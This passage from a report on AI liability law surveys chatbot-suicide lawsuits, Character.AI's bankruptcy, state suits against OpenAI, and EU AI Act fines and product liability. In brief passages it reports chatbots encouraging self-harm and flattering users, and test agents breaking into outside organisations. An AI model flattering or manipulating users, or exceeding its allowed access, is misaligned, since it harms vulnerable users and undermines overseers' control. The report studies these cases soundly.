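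One exception is that a hospital can be liable for failing to protect a suicidal patient, because it has taken charge of the patient's care. Another depends on the defendant's intent. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court decision, a careless defendant is liable only if the injury left the victim unable to resist the impulse to commit suicide, but a defendant who meant to cause serious distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. This gives plaintiffs a strong reason to allege more than carelessness. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct, alleging that it had deliberately relaxed ChatGPT's rules on discussing self-harm.

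No verdict in Raine has been reported, and no jury appears to have decided any chatbot-injury case. More than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone by June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Many of those in California's courts are now part of a single coordinated proceeding, in which one judge handles their shared disputes. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more lawsuits on 14 October and expect them to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A judge in such a proceeding often picks a few cases to try first, and the verdicts help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

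### Does Section 230 protect chatbots?

Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected American websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If somebody libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook.

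A chatbot company has trouble using Section 230 as a defence because no one else wrote the chatbot's reply. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and a company that trained the model, set its instructions and ran it on its own computers seems to fit that description. Stan reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, but few judges have ruled on the question in depth. In Garcia, the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and the argument that the app was not a product.

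The defence would be stronger if the chatbot had copied somebody else's words. If ChatGPT quoted a dangerous passage from a website, OpenAI could argue that the website had provided the information. Character.AI is a harder case because users write many of its characters' descriptions. Garcia's complaint alleged that even these custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

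Plaintiffs can also sue over a service's design rather than its content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles per hour. Section 230 did not apply because the claim was about Snap's own design. The same argument could apply to a chatbot that lacks an age check or has a feature that keeps a distressed child talking.

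### When the developer is bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that Adams told the court that legal costs were high, that litigation worried potential investors and that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

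But the company would have been in trouble even without the lawsuits. According to figures from Adams's declaration, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The lawsuits probably hurt the company most by scaring off investors who might have covered its losses.

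#### What injured users can collect

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts damages suits against the company. Anyone the company has injured can file a claim in the bankruptcy and share what is left after secured lenders, the costs of the case and certain priority debts have been paid. Injured people rank alongside ordinary suppliers, and both groups receive the same fraction of what they are owed.

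Character.ai has auctioned its assets in bankruptcy. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, and that Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The cash part of the larger bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids would bring in about $44.7 million in cash if the court approves them at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million of debt when it filed for bankruptcy.

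Suppose that the costs of the case and the debts that rank first take $10 million of the cash, ordinary creditors are owed $50 million and injured users are owed another $50 million. Everyone would get

$34.7 million ÷ $100 million ≈ 35 cents on the dollar

so a family with a $10 million claim would collect about $3.5 million. The real fraction could be very different, since nobody has yet established what the injury claims are worth. For comparison, the jury in the Tesla case put one couple's pain and suffering over their daughter's death at $59 million, more than the cash from both bids. Character Technologies is thus close to the judgment-proof company of the economic models.

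The families who settled in January may have done better, depending on who paid them and when. Other creditors can sometimes recover payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, but they normally couldn't recover money that Google paid from its own funds.

#### Who else might pay

The buyer of the app will probably owe nothing for earlier injuries. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell the assets "free and clear" of claims, so victims would have a claim on the sale money but not against the new owner. A buyer would pay much less for a business that came with unlimited lawsuits, which would leave less money for the victims. The new owner will still be liable for harm from its own conduct.

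| Possible payer | When it would have to pay |
|---|---|
| Character Technologies' insurers | If a policy covers the injury |
| Buyer of the app | Normally only for harm after the sale |
| Google | If it made part of a defective product or knowingly helped in the wrongdoing |
| The founders | For their own wrongdoing |
| Other investors | Only if a court disregards the company's separate legal existence |
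| Shareholders bought out in 2024 | If the payments left the company unable to meet its debts |

Google is the most promising of these for a family that has not yet settled. The halt on lawsuits normally protects only the bankrupt company, and Google could pay any likely award in full. A bankruptcy plan also cannot simply release Google from liability. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court refused to let the family that owned an opioid manufacturer use the company's bankruptcy to escape victims' claims without the victims' consent. But a family would still have to prove that Google was responsible for the chatbot, and no court has decided whether it was.

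Investors are much safer, because owning shares in a company does not make a person liable for its torts. Under the exception that the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out in Garcia, a plaintiff has to show that the shareholders controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it fraudulently or improperly, and that this use caused the injury. A plaintiff could hardly ever show this about a venture capital fund with a minority stake and a board seat.

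There may be another way to reach some of the investors' money. According to press reports in 2024, the Google deal bought out earlier shareholders. Creditors can sometimes recover payments to shareholders if the company received too little in return and could not then pay its debts. Federal bankruptcy law covers payments made up to two years before a bankruptcy filing, and the deal was two years and two months old when the company filed, but state laws often go back four years. The case would be difficult because the company survived for more than two years after the deal.

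#### A penalty that does not need money

A state can keep enforcing its consumer-protection laws against a bankrupt company, but it can't collect a fine outside the bankruptcy. Forty-two attorneys general have instead moved to block a bankrupt chatbot startup from selling its user data, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The attorneys general say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors.

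The company has since said that it will not transfer accounts belonging to under-18s. The attorneys general want the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, cites earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy algorithms built from improperly collected data, including data a weight-loss app collected on children. Such an order can deter even a company with no cash, since its models may be the most valuable thing it owns. It would also shrink the fund for injured users, because the company can't sell a model it has to destroy.

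### Nine states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe while hiding serious risks, including risks to children. The state wants damages on behalf of Floridians and an end to the practices (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Stan reports that the penalties could run into the billions. Florida's consumer-protection statute generally allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so a $1 billion penalty would require a court to find 100,000 such violations.

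Uthmeier also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Florida courts allow this under the statute if an individual participated directly in the deception or had the power to control it. Personal liability could deter executives more than a fine that falls on the company's shareholders.

Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same lawyers and many identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Bernard and Hendrix list examples of harm that range from encouraging suicide, violence and delusions to bad advice about medicine and tax. The states also object that ChatGPT flatters users and imitates emotion, which they regard as a way of keeping people hooked. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents,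 which California also sued over a month later.

#### The Meta model

The complaints resemble those that many states brought against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, from 2023. The states accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers to young users, designing its services to be addictive and collecting children's data without proper consent. Meta settled in August 2026. Stan says the same legal approach had already produced $375 million in social media verdicts.

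This approach suits a public enforcer because the state has to show that OpenAI said something misleading, not that a chatbot caused any particular death. A misleading statement is much easier to prove than what was in a teenager's mind.

The states have to identify a statement that was false. OpenAI can argue that a phrase like "trustworthy and reliable" is ordinary advertising that no reasonable parent would treat as a guarantee, and courts often excuse vague boasts. A specific claim about testing or the app's suitability for 13-year-olds would be easier to disprove. As with published safety frameworks, companies may respond to the law by promising less. Section 230 will probably be less useful to OpenAI than it was to Meta, because OpenAI's model writes the messages that the states complain about.

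Nine state courts could now interpret similar claims differently and each order OpenAI to make different changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to seek one settlement with all the states suing it, as Meta did. A family like the Raines would still have to win its own case.

### Can a developer be guilty of a shooting?

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution opened a criminal investigation in spring 2026 after reading the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has not been charged. It has said that ChatGPT did not encourage him and gave factual answers of a kind widely available online.

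The simplest charge would be helping with murder. In Florida, a person who aids or encourages a crime is as guilty as the one who commits it, but only if the helper intended the crime to happen. A friend who knowingly advised the gunman could meet that test. ChatGPT cannot commit a crime itself, so the charge would require that someone at OpenAI knew about the plan and wanted it to succeed. There is no public evidence that anyone did.

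To prove manslaughter by culpable negligence, the prosecutor would have to show beyond reasonable doubt a reckless disregard for human life, but not an intention to kill. Florida's courts have long used much the same standard for punitive damages. In the Autopilot case, a Florida jury found that Tesla's conduct met the standard for punitive damages, which Tesla disputed. That jury needed less certainty than a criminal jury would.

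To prove recklessness, prosecutors would need evidence that OpenAI's managers had learned ChatGPT was helping people plan attacks and consciously did nothing, or that they had switched off a safeguard they knew was necessary. The conversations alone would not prove this, because they don't show what the managers knew. Even with such evidence, a court might find that the gunman alone caused the deaths because he chose to shoot, particularly if he could have learned the same things from a search engine.

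Even a conviction might cost OpenAI very little. Manslaughter is normally a second-degree felony in Florida, with a basic maximum fine of $10,000, although a court can instead impose a fine of twice what the offender gained or the victim lost. The investigation may be the greater threat, because it could expose internal documents that the families and other states would use.

Uthmeier wants the legislature to create stronger penalties. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes a proposal to make companies whose chatbots take part in criminal activity pay heavy fines, compensate victims and accept monitors. Victims would then not need to sue separately for damages. The monitors would provide some of the oversight that a regulator would, as quarterly meetings with federal officials did after the Cruise crash.

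Much would depend on what "taking part" means. A chatbot that tells somebody a shop's opening hours may help a burglar, and a company fined for that would either make its chatbot refuse harmless questions or accept the fines as a routine expense. The law would be more useful if it punished a company for ignoring a warning, for instance when its own software had flagged a user's plan for an attack and nobody had reviewed it.

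### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that give humanlike answers and can meet a person's social needs, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The operator also may not let the chatbot talk to users without a published procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service.

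The rules are stricter when the operator knows a user is a minor. The operator must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. It must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. Character.AI's users spend about two hours a day on the platform, according to company legal filings cited by KQED, so a typical child might never see a reminder.

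The word "knows" is another weakness, because a company that checks ages carefully takes on more duties than one that doesn't check. The law would be harder to avoid if it also covered operators that ought to know a user is a child.

Unlike California's frontier AI statute, SB 243 lets victims enforce it. Anyone who suffers an actual injury because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 minimum matters when a loss is real but hard to value, such as a child's distress. In a class action with 50,000 injured children, damages would be at least $50 million. The injury requirement should prevent lawsuits by people who merely noticed that a reminder was missing.

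When a user has died, the statute may be more useful as evidence of what reasonable care required. The family could argue negligence per se, and would be in a stronger position than the frozen-food company that Pellam's model harmed, because the legislature plainly wrote the self-harm rule to protect users at risk of suicide. A company could not easily argue, as the shipowner did in *Gorris v Scott*, that the rule was meant to prevent some other kind of harm. But the family would still have to show that a proper procedure would have prevented the death. The law did not exist when Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine died, so neither family could sue under it.

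New York's companion-chatbot law, in force since November 2025, relies instead on the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An attorney general can act before anyone is hurt, but has many other laws to enforce and may never pursue a small operator.

### Did the lawsuits make chatbots safer?

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products after families sued them. Egypt Independent reports that Character.AI's changes came "in the wake of the lawsuits", and the dates seem to support that.

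| Date | Legal event | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2024 | No family had yet sued | Character.AI stops rating its app as suitable for 12-year-olds |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces pop-ups that direct users to crisis help |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s |
| April 2025 | None aimed at this problem | OpenAI withdraws an update that made ChatGPT too flattering |
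| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI announces parental controls, then launches them |
| September–October 2025 | A federal inquiry, three more suits against Character.AI, SB 243 and a Senate bill | Character.AI announces that it will block under-18s from open-ended chats |

A change made a day or a month after a lawsuit may have had another cause. Character.AI announced its pop-ups at about the time Garcia sued, but a company can't usually design and test a new feature overnight. It had probably been working on the pop-ups already, perhaps because it expected a lawsuit or because it knew about Sewell's death. The lawsuit may have affected only when the company announced them.

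Character.AI's block on under-18s is the most drastic change in the table and the hardest to explain. The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025, and three families sued five days later. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October, and two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors on 28 October. Character.AI announced the block the next day. Any decision in those seven weeks would have come within four weeks of some legal event, so we can't tell from the timing which event mattered, if any did.

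OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within a few days, after users complained and mocked the model in public, and without any lawsuit over the update. Concern for reputation can evidently make a developer fix a chatbot quickly, at least when the fault is obvious to everybody. A fault that appears only in the private conversations of a few vulnerable people causes less public embarrassment, so a lawsuit may do more in such cases, if only by making those conversations public.

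Researchers could learn more by comparing companies. If developers that were sued by families added protections for children sooner than similar developers that weren't, the lawsuits would be a likelier explanation. The comparison would be imperfect, because families would tend to sue the most popular or most dangerous services. Internal documents about why companies made the changes would be better evidence. Garcia's lawyers might have shown such documents to a jury, but her case settled. They may still come out in the coordinated cases against OpenAI.

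None of this would show that fewer people had been hurt. Children can lie about their age or move to another chatbot. Nearly a year after Character.AI's block began, KQED put the company's monthly users at roughly 12 million, including at least 2 million children, though some of these children may have used only the stories and videos that the company still allowed. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. Those figures will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at detecting distress.

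## The European Union: AI Act fines and product liability

The European Union relies more on regulation and fines than the American states do. Its AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since 2024, sets safety duties for AI models and for many products built with them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a model's developer a percentage of its worldwide revenue. Injured people must claim damages under other laws, mainly the Product Liability Directive, which the EU has rewritten to cover software.

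### Duties for models with systemic risk

The AI Act calls the developer of a general-purpose model its "provider". Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to harm public health, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and there is no revenue threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

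- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate its systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from intruders

These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A provider must notify the Commission that it is developing such a model but does not need a licence to release it.

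A duty to "mitigate" risks is vague, so in July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a framework, much as SB 53 requires, and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. The framework must cover cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also reports on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers.

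Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers have signed, though Meta refused in 2025. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office expects companies that haven't signed to meet the Code's standards in another way.

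Developers gain less from vague promises under the AI Act than under SB 53, because the Act requires them to mitigate the risk itself. The Commission could fine Pellam for a weak plan even if Pellam had followed it perfectly.

### Eleven days of revenue

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, an official copy of the amended text. For a company with $40 billion in yearly turnover, about what OpenAI would take in at its third-quarter rate, the limit is

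3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

or about 11 days of revenue. A first violation of SB 53 would cost the same company at most 13 minutes of revenue.

A fine this large could be a serious deterrent. If officials caught one breach in ten, the fine would have to exceed $320 million to justify Pellam's $32 million security precaution. The EU's maximum reaches that level for any company with a turnover of more than about $10.7 billion. But a start-up with a dangerous model and hardly any sales would risk only €15 million. A fast-growing company also faces a lower maximum because the fine is based on the previous year's turnover. If the $40 billion company had taken in $20 billion the year before, its maximum fine would be $600 million.

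The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but it doesn't have to show that anybody was hurt. It must also give the provider a chance to answer its preliminary findings. The fine has to be proportionate to the breach, so few companies are likely to pay the maximum. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

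Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall resembles the California DMV's power over driverless cars, and none of the three American frontier AI statutes grants a similar power. The AI Office says it will normally try "technical compliance dialogues" before using any of these powers.

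### Investigations, but no reported fine

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

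Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is again the AI Act's exclusion of research and pre-release testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the Act applies that broadly. The Commission's argument would be stronger for a model already on sale in the EU, since later tests of it would not be pre-release testing.

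Even with the exclusion, the Commission can fine a provider up to the same 3% for giving it incorrect or incomplete information, so a misleading reply could cost the $40 billion company up to $1.2 billion. By comparison, Cruise's three fines for what it told American officials came to about $2.1 million.

Detection may be the weakest part of the system. In July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU was setting up a team of 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Pour Demain and other groups have since written to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and that officials need to be able to check them. The AI Office has opened channels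 for whistleblowers and complaints, which may raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspections.

The Commission can also use laws that are not specific to AI, such as the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the social network X under that act after sexualised images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

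### Why the high-risk rules are late

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component of a machine. These rules cover testing, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

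The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the postponement it introduced: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. Together, these delays had made the rules more burdensome than the EU expected. The duties of general-purpose model providers are unchanged, but the postponement affects people seeking damages, because the new product liability rules make a claim easier when a product breaks a safety law.

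### Software as a product

The EU first adopted common rules on product liability in 1985. A victim had to prove that a product was defective and had caused harm, but not that the manufacturer had been careless. It was unclear whether software counted as a product, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists it as one. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, which the EU corrected in May from 9 December. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so the new ones may not cover a model released in November 2026 unless its developer modifies it substantially.

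DataGuidance's *EU* points to a recital, or explanatory note, under which the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. This gives European victims a clearer answer than American courts have given so far. But the same recital excludes information as such from what counts as a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company might argue that a harmful answer is also just information. The victim would reply that software produced the answer, and that software is a product.

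Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. The frozen-food company could not use the Directive to recover its $40 million, and Hugging Face could not use it either. Both would need another kind of claim, such as negligence under national law.

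Member states must write EU directives into national law, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. If a state misses it, a victim there cannot enforce the Directive against a private company. The state's courts must interpret existing national law to fit the Directive as far as they can, and a victim who still loses out may be able to sue the state.

### One injured user's claim

Suppose that in 2029 Inês, a diabetic in Lisbon, buys an app that a company called Dosewell built on Pellam's model to recommend insulin doses. The app recommends ten times the right dose. She takes it, spends two weeks in hospital and loses €20,000 in earnings.

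Inês has to prove a defect, her loss and the causal link between them. The evidence of a defect is on Dosewell's computers, and in many European countries a claimant has much weaker rights to the other side's documents than in the United States. The Directive requires Dosewell to disclose relevant evidence once Inês has shown that her claim is plausible. Her hospital record and a screenshot of the recommendation should be enough to show that. The judge must limit disclosure to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets.

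The documents show that Dosewell's app did not meet the accuracy requirement in the AI Act's high-risk rules. The court then presumes that the app was defective, because that requirement is a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. Hiding the documents would not help Dosewell, because the court also presumes a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence.

| What Inês must establish | What she shows | What the court then presumes |
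|---|---|---|
| Defect | The app broke a mandatory safety rule, or Dosewell withheld evidence | The app was defective |
| Causation | An overdose is a typical result of this defect | The defect caused her injury |
| Loss | Hospital records and lost earnings | Nothing; she must prove it |

Dosewell can rebut either presumption, for instance by proving that Inês took a different dose from the one on the screen. If the science is too complicated for a claimant to prove a defect or causation even after disclosure, the court can presume either one once she shows that it is likely. The European rule therefore goes further than American negligence per se, which usually requires the victim to prove causation.

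If Inês were injured in 2027 instead, the AI Act's high-risk rules would not yet apply to the app. She could still rely on EU law for medical devices, which already requires makers to validate their software. Users of products that have no specific safety law would lose more from the delay.

#### Could Inês rely on Pellam's breach?

Pellam's model is a component of the app. If a defect in the model made the app defective, Inês could recover her whole loss from either company, which would protect her if Dosewell went bankrupt. No contract term can take this right away from her.

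Inês might try to prove the defect by showing that Pellam had not tested its model as Article 55 requires. Pellam would argue, like the shipowner in *Gorris*, that Article 55 is meant to prevent large-scale harms, not one person's overdose. It could also argue that a duty to assess systemic risk is not a product safety requirement. If a court accepted either argument, a Commission fine against Pellam would be useful background for Inês but would not trigger the presumption. The formal link between regulation and damages is clearest for the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed, and much less certain for the frontier-model duties already in force.

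Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. This ban may provide a better link to product liability because it plainly protects the person in the picture. If she developed a medically recognised psychological injury, she could argue that the missing safeguards made the system defective.

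### Risks that nobody could have discovered

Dosewell would escape liability if it proved that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while the app was on the market under its control. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the manufacturer or its industry had it.

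This defence will rarely protect developers from liability for familiar faults. Every developer knows that language models invent facts and that users find ways around safeguards, and the defence usually fails if an existing test would have found the fault. It could work for an entirely new danger, such as an ability that no existing test could detect. Developers would then escape liability for some of the most worrying accidents. Member states can remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they have a good public-interest reason, and states that did without it under the old Directive, as Finland and Luxembourg did, can keep their rules.

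A developer remains responsible for a model for as long as it controls the model. If Pellam runs a model on its own computers and can update it, Pellam is liable for defects that arise from updates, or from failing to provide an update that safety requires, even if the model was safe when it was released.

Manufacturers can also avoid liability under the Directive by showing that they never put the product on the market or into commercial use. If an unreleased model gets out of a laboratory and injures somebody, the victim may therefore get no compensation under the Directive, and the AI Act's research exclusion may also prevent a fine. The victim would then have to prove negligence under national law.

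### The directive that the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission tried to make those negligence cases easier by proposing the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to claims based on fault. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) describes its two main tools. A victim could have asked a court to make the provider of a high-risk system disclose evidence, and the court could have presumed a causal link between the provider's fault and what the AI system did.

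A presumption could have spared the frozen-food company from proving that the skipped test would have led Pellam to fix its model. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal would have been available to businesses and to victims of discrimination by an AI system. It might not have helped the frozen-food company, though, because Pellam's general-purpose model would not automatically have been high-risk, and for systems that weren't high-risk, the court would have applied the presumption only if causation was excessively difficult to prove. Even with the presumption, the company would have had to show that the worm came from Pellam's model.

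In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states and the European Parliament. At the time, the Commission was trying to simplify EU technology law, and the American government was criticising European regulation. Some supporters of the proposal suspected that pressure from technology companies had influenced the decision more than the deadlock had.

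Opponents thought the proposal duplicated the new product liability rules, and they wanted to see how the AI Act worked before adding more law. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament leading work on the proposal, wanted to keep it because without common rules a victim's chances would depend on which of 27 legal systems heard the case. Voss had the better argument where product liability excludes the loss. If an AI agent hacks one business in Poland and another in Portugal, the two may now have to prove their cases under different rules, even if the same developer made the same mistake.

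### Why European courts rarely punish with damages

In most EU countries, damages are meant to put victims in the position they would have been in without the harm, and punishment is left to the state. Lawyers in these countries object that punitive damages punish a defendant without the protections of a criminal trial and give the victim a windfall. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the $400,000 punitive part of a Californian judgment, though it enforced the compensation. Ireland, whose law developed from English law, allows punitive damages in some cases. EU law on price-fixing cartels expressly bars them.

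Without punitive damages, European damages law has no easy way to correct for victims who never sue. If an app injured 1,000 people at a cost of €20,000 each and only 100 of them claimed, its maker would pay €2 million for €20 million of harm. An American court could in principle increase the awards tenfold. In Europe, a regulator's fine has to make up the €18 million shortfall in deterrence, and the money goes to public funds. Fines under the AI Act depend on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so they may be far above or below €18 million.

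Group lawsuits can reduce the problem. An EU directive of 2020 lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, including over breaches of the AI Act. If such a case included 900 of the 1,000 victims, compensation alone would total €18 million.

A manufacturer can also owe victims more compensation in Europe than in America when several people share the blame. Under the new Directive, a third person's fault doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. In the Autopilot case, Tesla would have owed the victims' full loss of $129 million instead of its $42.6 million share, though it could have tried to recover some of the money from the driver. A European court would probably have put a much lower value on the victims' pain and suffering, and Tesla would not have paid the $200 million in punitive damages. In misuse cases, a developer whose defective safeguards helped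 a criminal could not reduce a victim's damages by blaming the criminal.

### The case for putting liability first

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Kretschmer and colleagues, four academics in law and economics, argued that the EU had chosen the wrong main instrument. The Act works backwards from possible harms to measures that might prevent them, which they thought unsuitable for a technology with so many uses, many not yet thought of. They expected companies to look for ways around the rules, but argued that a company that has to pay for bad outcomes has a reason to prevent them by whatever method works.

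They gave two examples of rules they expected to fail. The draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is almost impossible, partly because the facts keep changing. It also relied on human overseers, who are often too slow to stop a mistake and may be less accurate than the system they are watching.

Kretschmer and colleagues proposed replacing most of the high-risk rules with liability divided according to who could prevent the problem. Their example of a system that needs few updates is a car park camera that reads number plates. If a country changes the design of its plates, the developer should be liable for failing to update the software. If someone gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. For a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, the developer and the company that offers it should be jointly liable for deliberate manipulation,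 because preventing it takes both of them. Developers could escape liability only by disclosing enough about their data and other inputs.

Some of their criticism has held up well. The final Act softened the data rule, which now requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The postponement of the high-risk rules also supports their complaint about complexity, since the EU found the burden heavier than it expected. The new Product Liability Directive adopts part of their approach by making developers of software and components liable for defects. But the EU withdrew the proposal that would have strengthened fault-based claims, so Europe has more regulation and less liability than they wanted.

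Their argument is much weaker for frontier models. They focus on bad data and unreliable outputs, where the victim can often identify the product and the loss is small enough for a company to pay. They don't explain how damages would deter a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe, or one whose victims never discover which model harmed them. They accept that society may want to ban some AI systems in advance and that others may carry risks like those of nuclear technology. For those systems, they remain open to the kind of regulation they would mostly replace elsewhere.

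## The proposal to make damages the main channel

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, has proposed a way for damages to deter even developers that could not pay for a catastrophe. He would add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of catastrophe, so that developers pay for that risk. He would also make frontier developers strictly liable. Weil set out the proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article he first circulated in 2024.

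### Paying for near misses

In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a release with a 50% chance of earning the developer $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer's owners can lose only their company and their own lives, so the bet may look excellent to them, but everyone else bears most of the risk. Economists call harm imposed on others an externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever creates it pay.

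A tax can do this for carbon dioxide, because every ton does the same damage whoever emits it. But two AI models of the same size can pose very different risks, depending on how carefully their developers worked. Weil therefore prefers damages, which depend on what a particular model did. Damages also leave the developer to work out how to prevent harm, which he considers essential because nobody yet knows what rules would make a very capable model safe.

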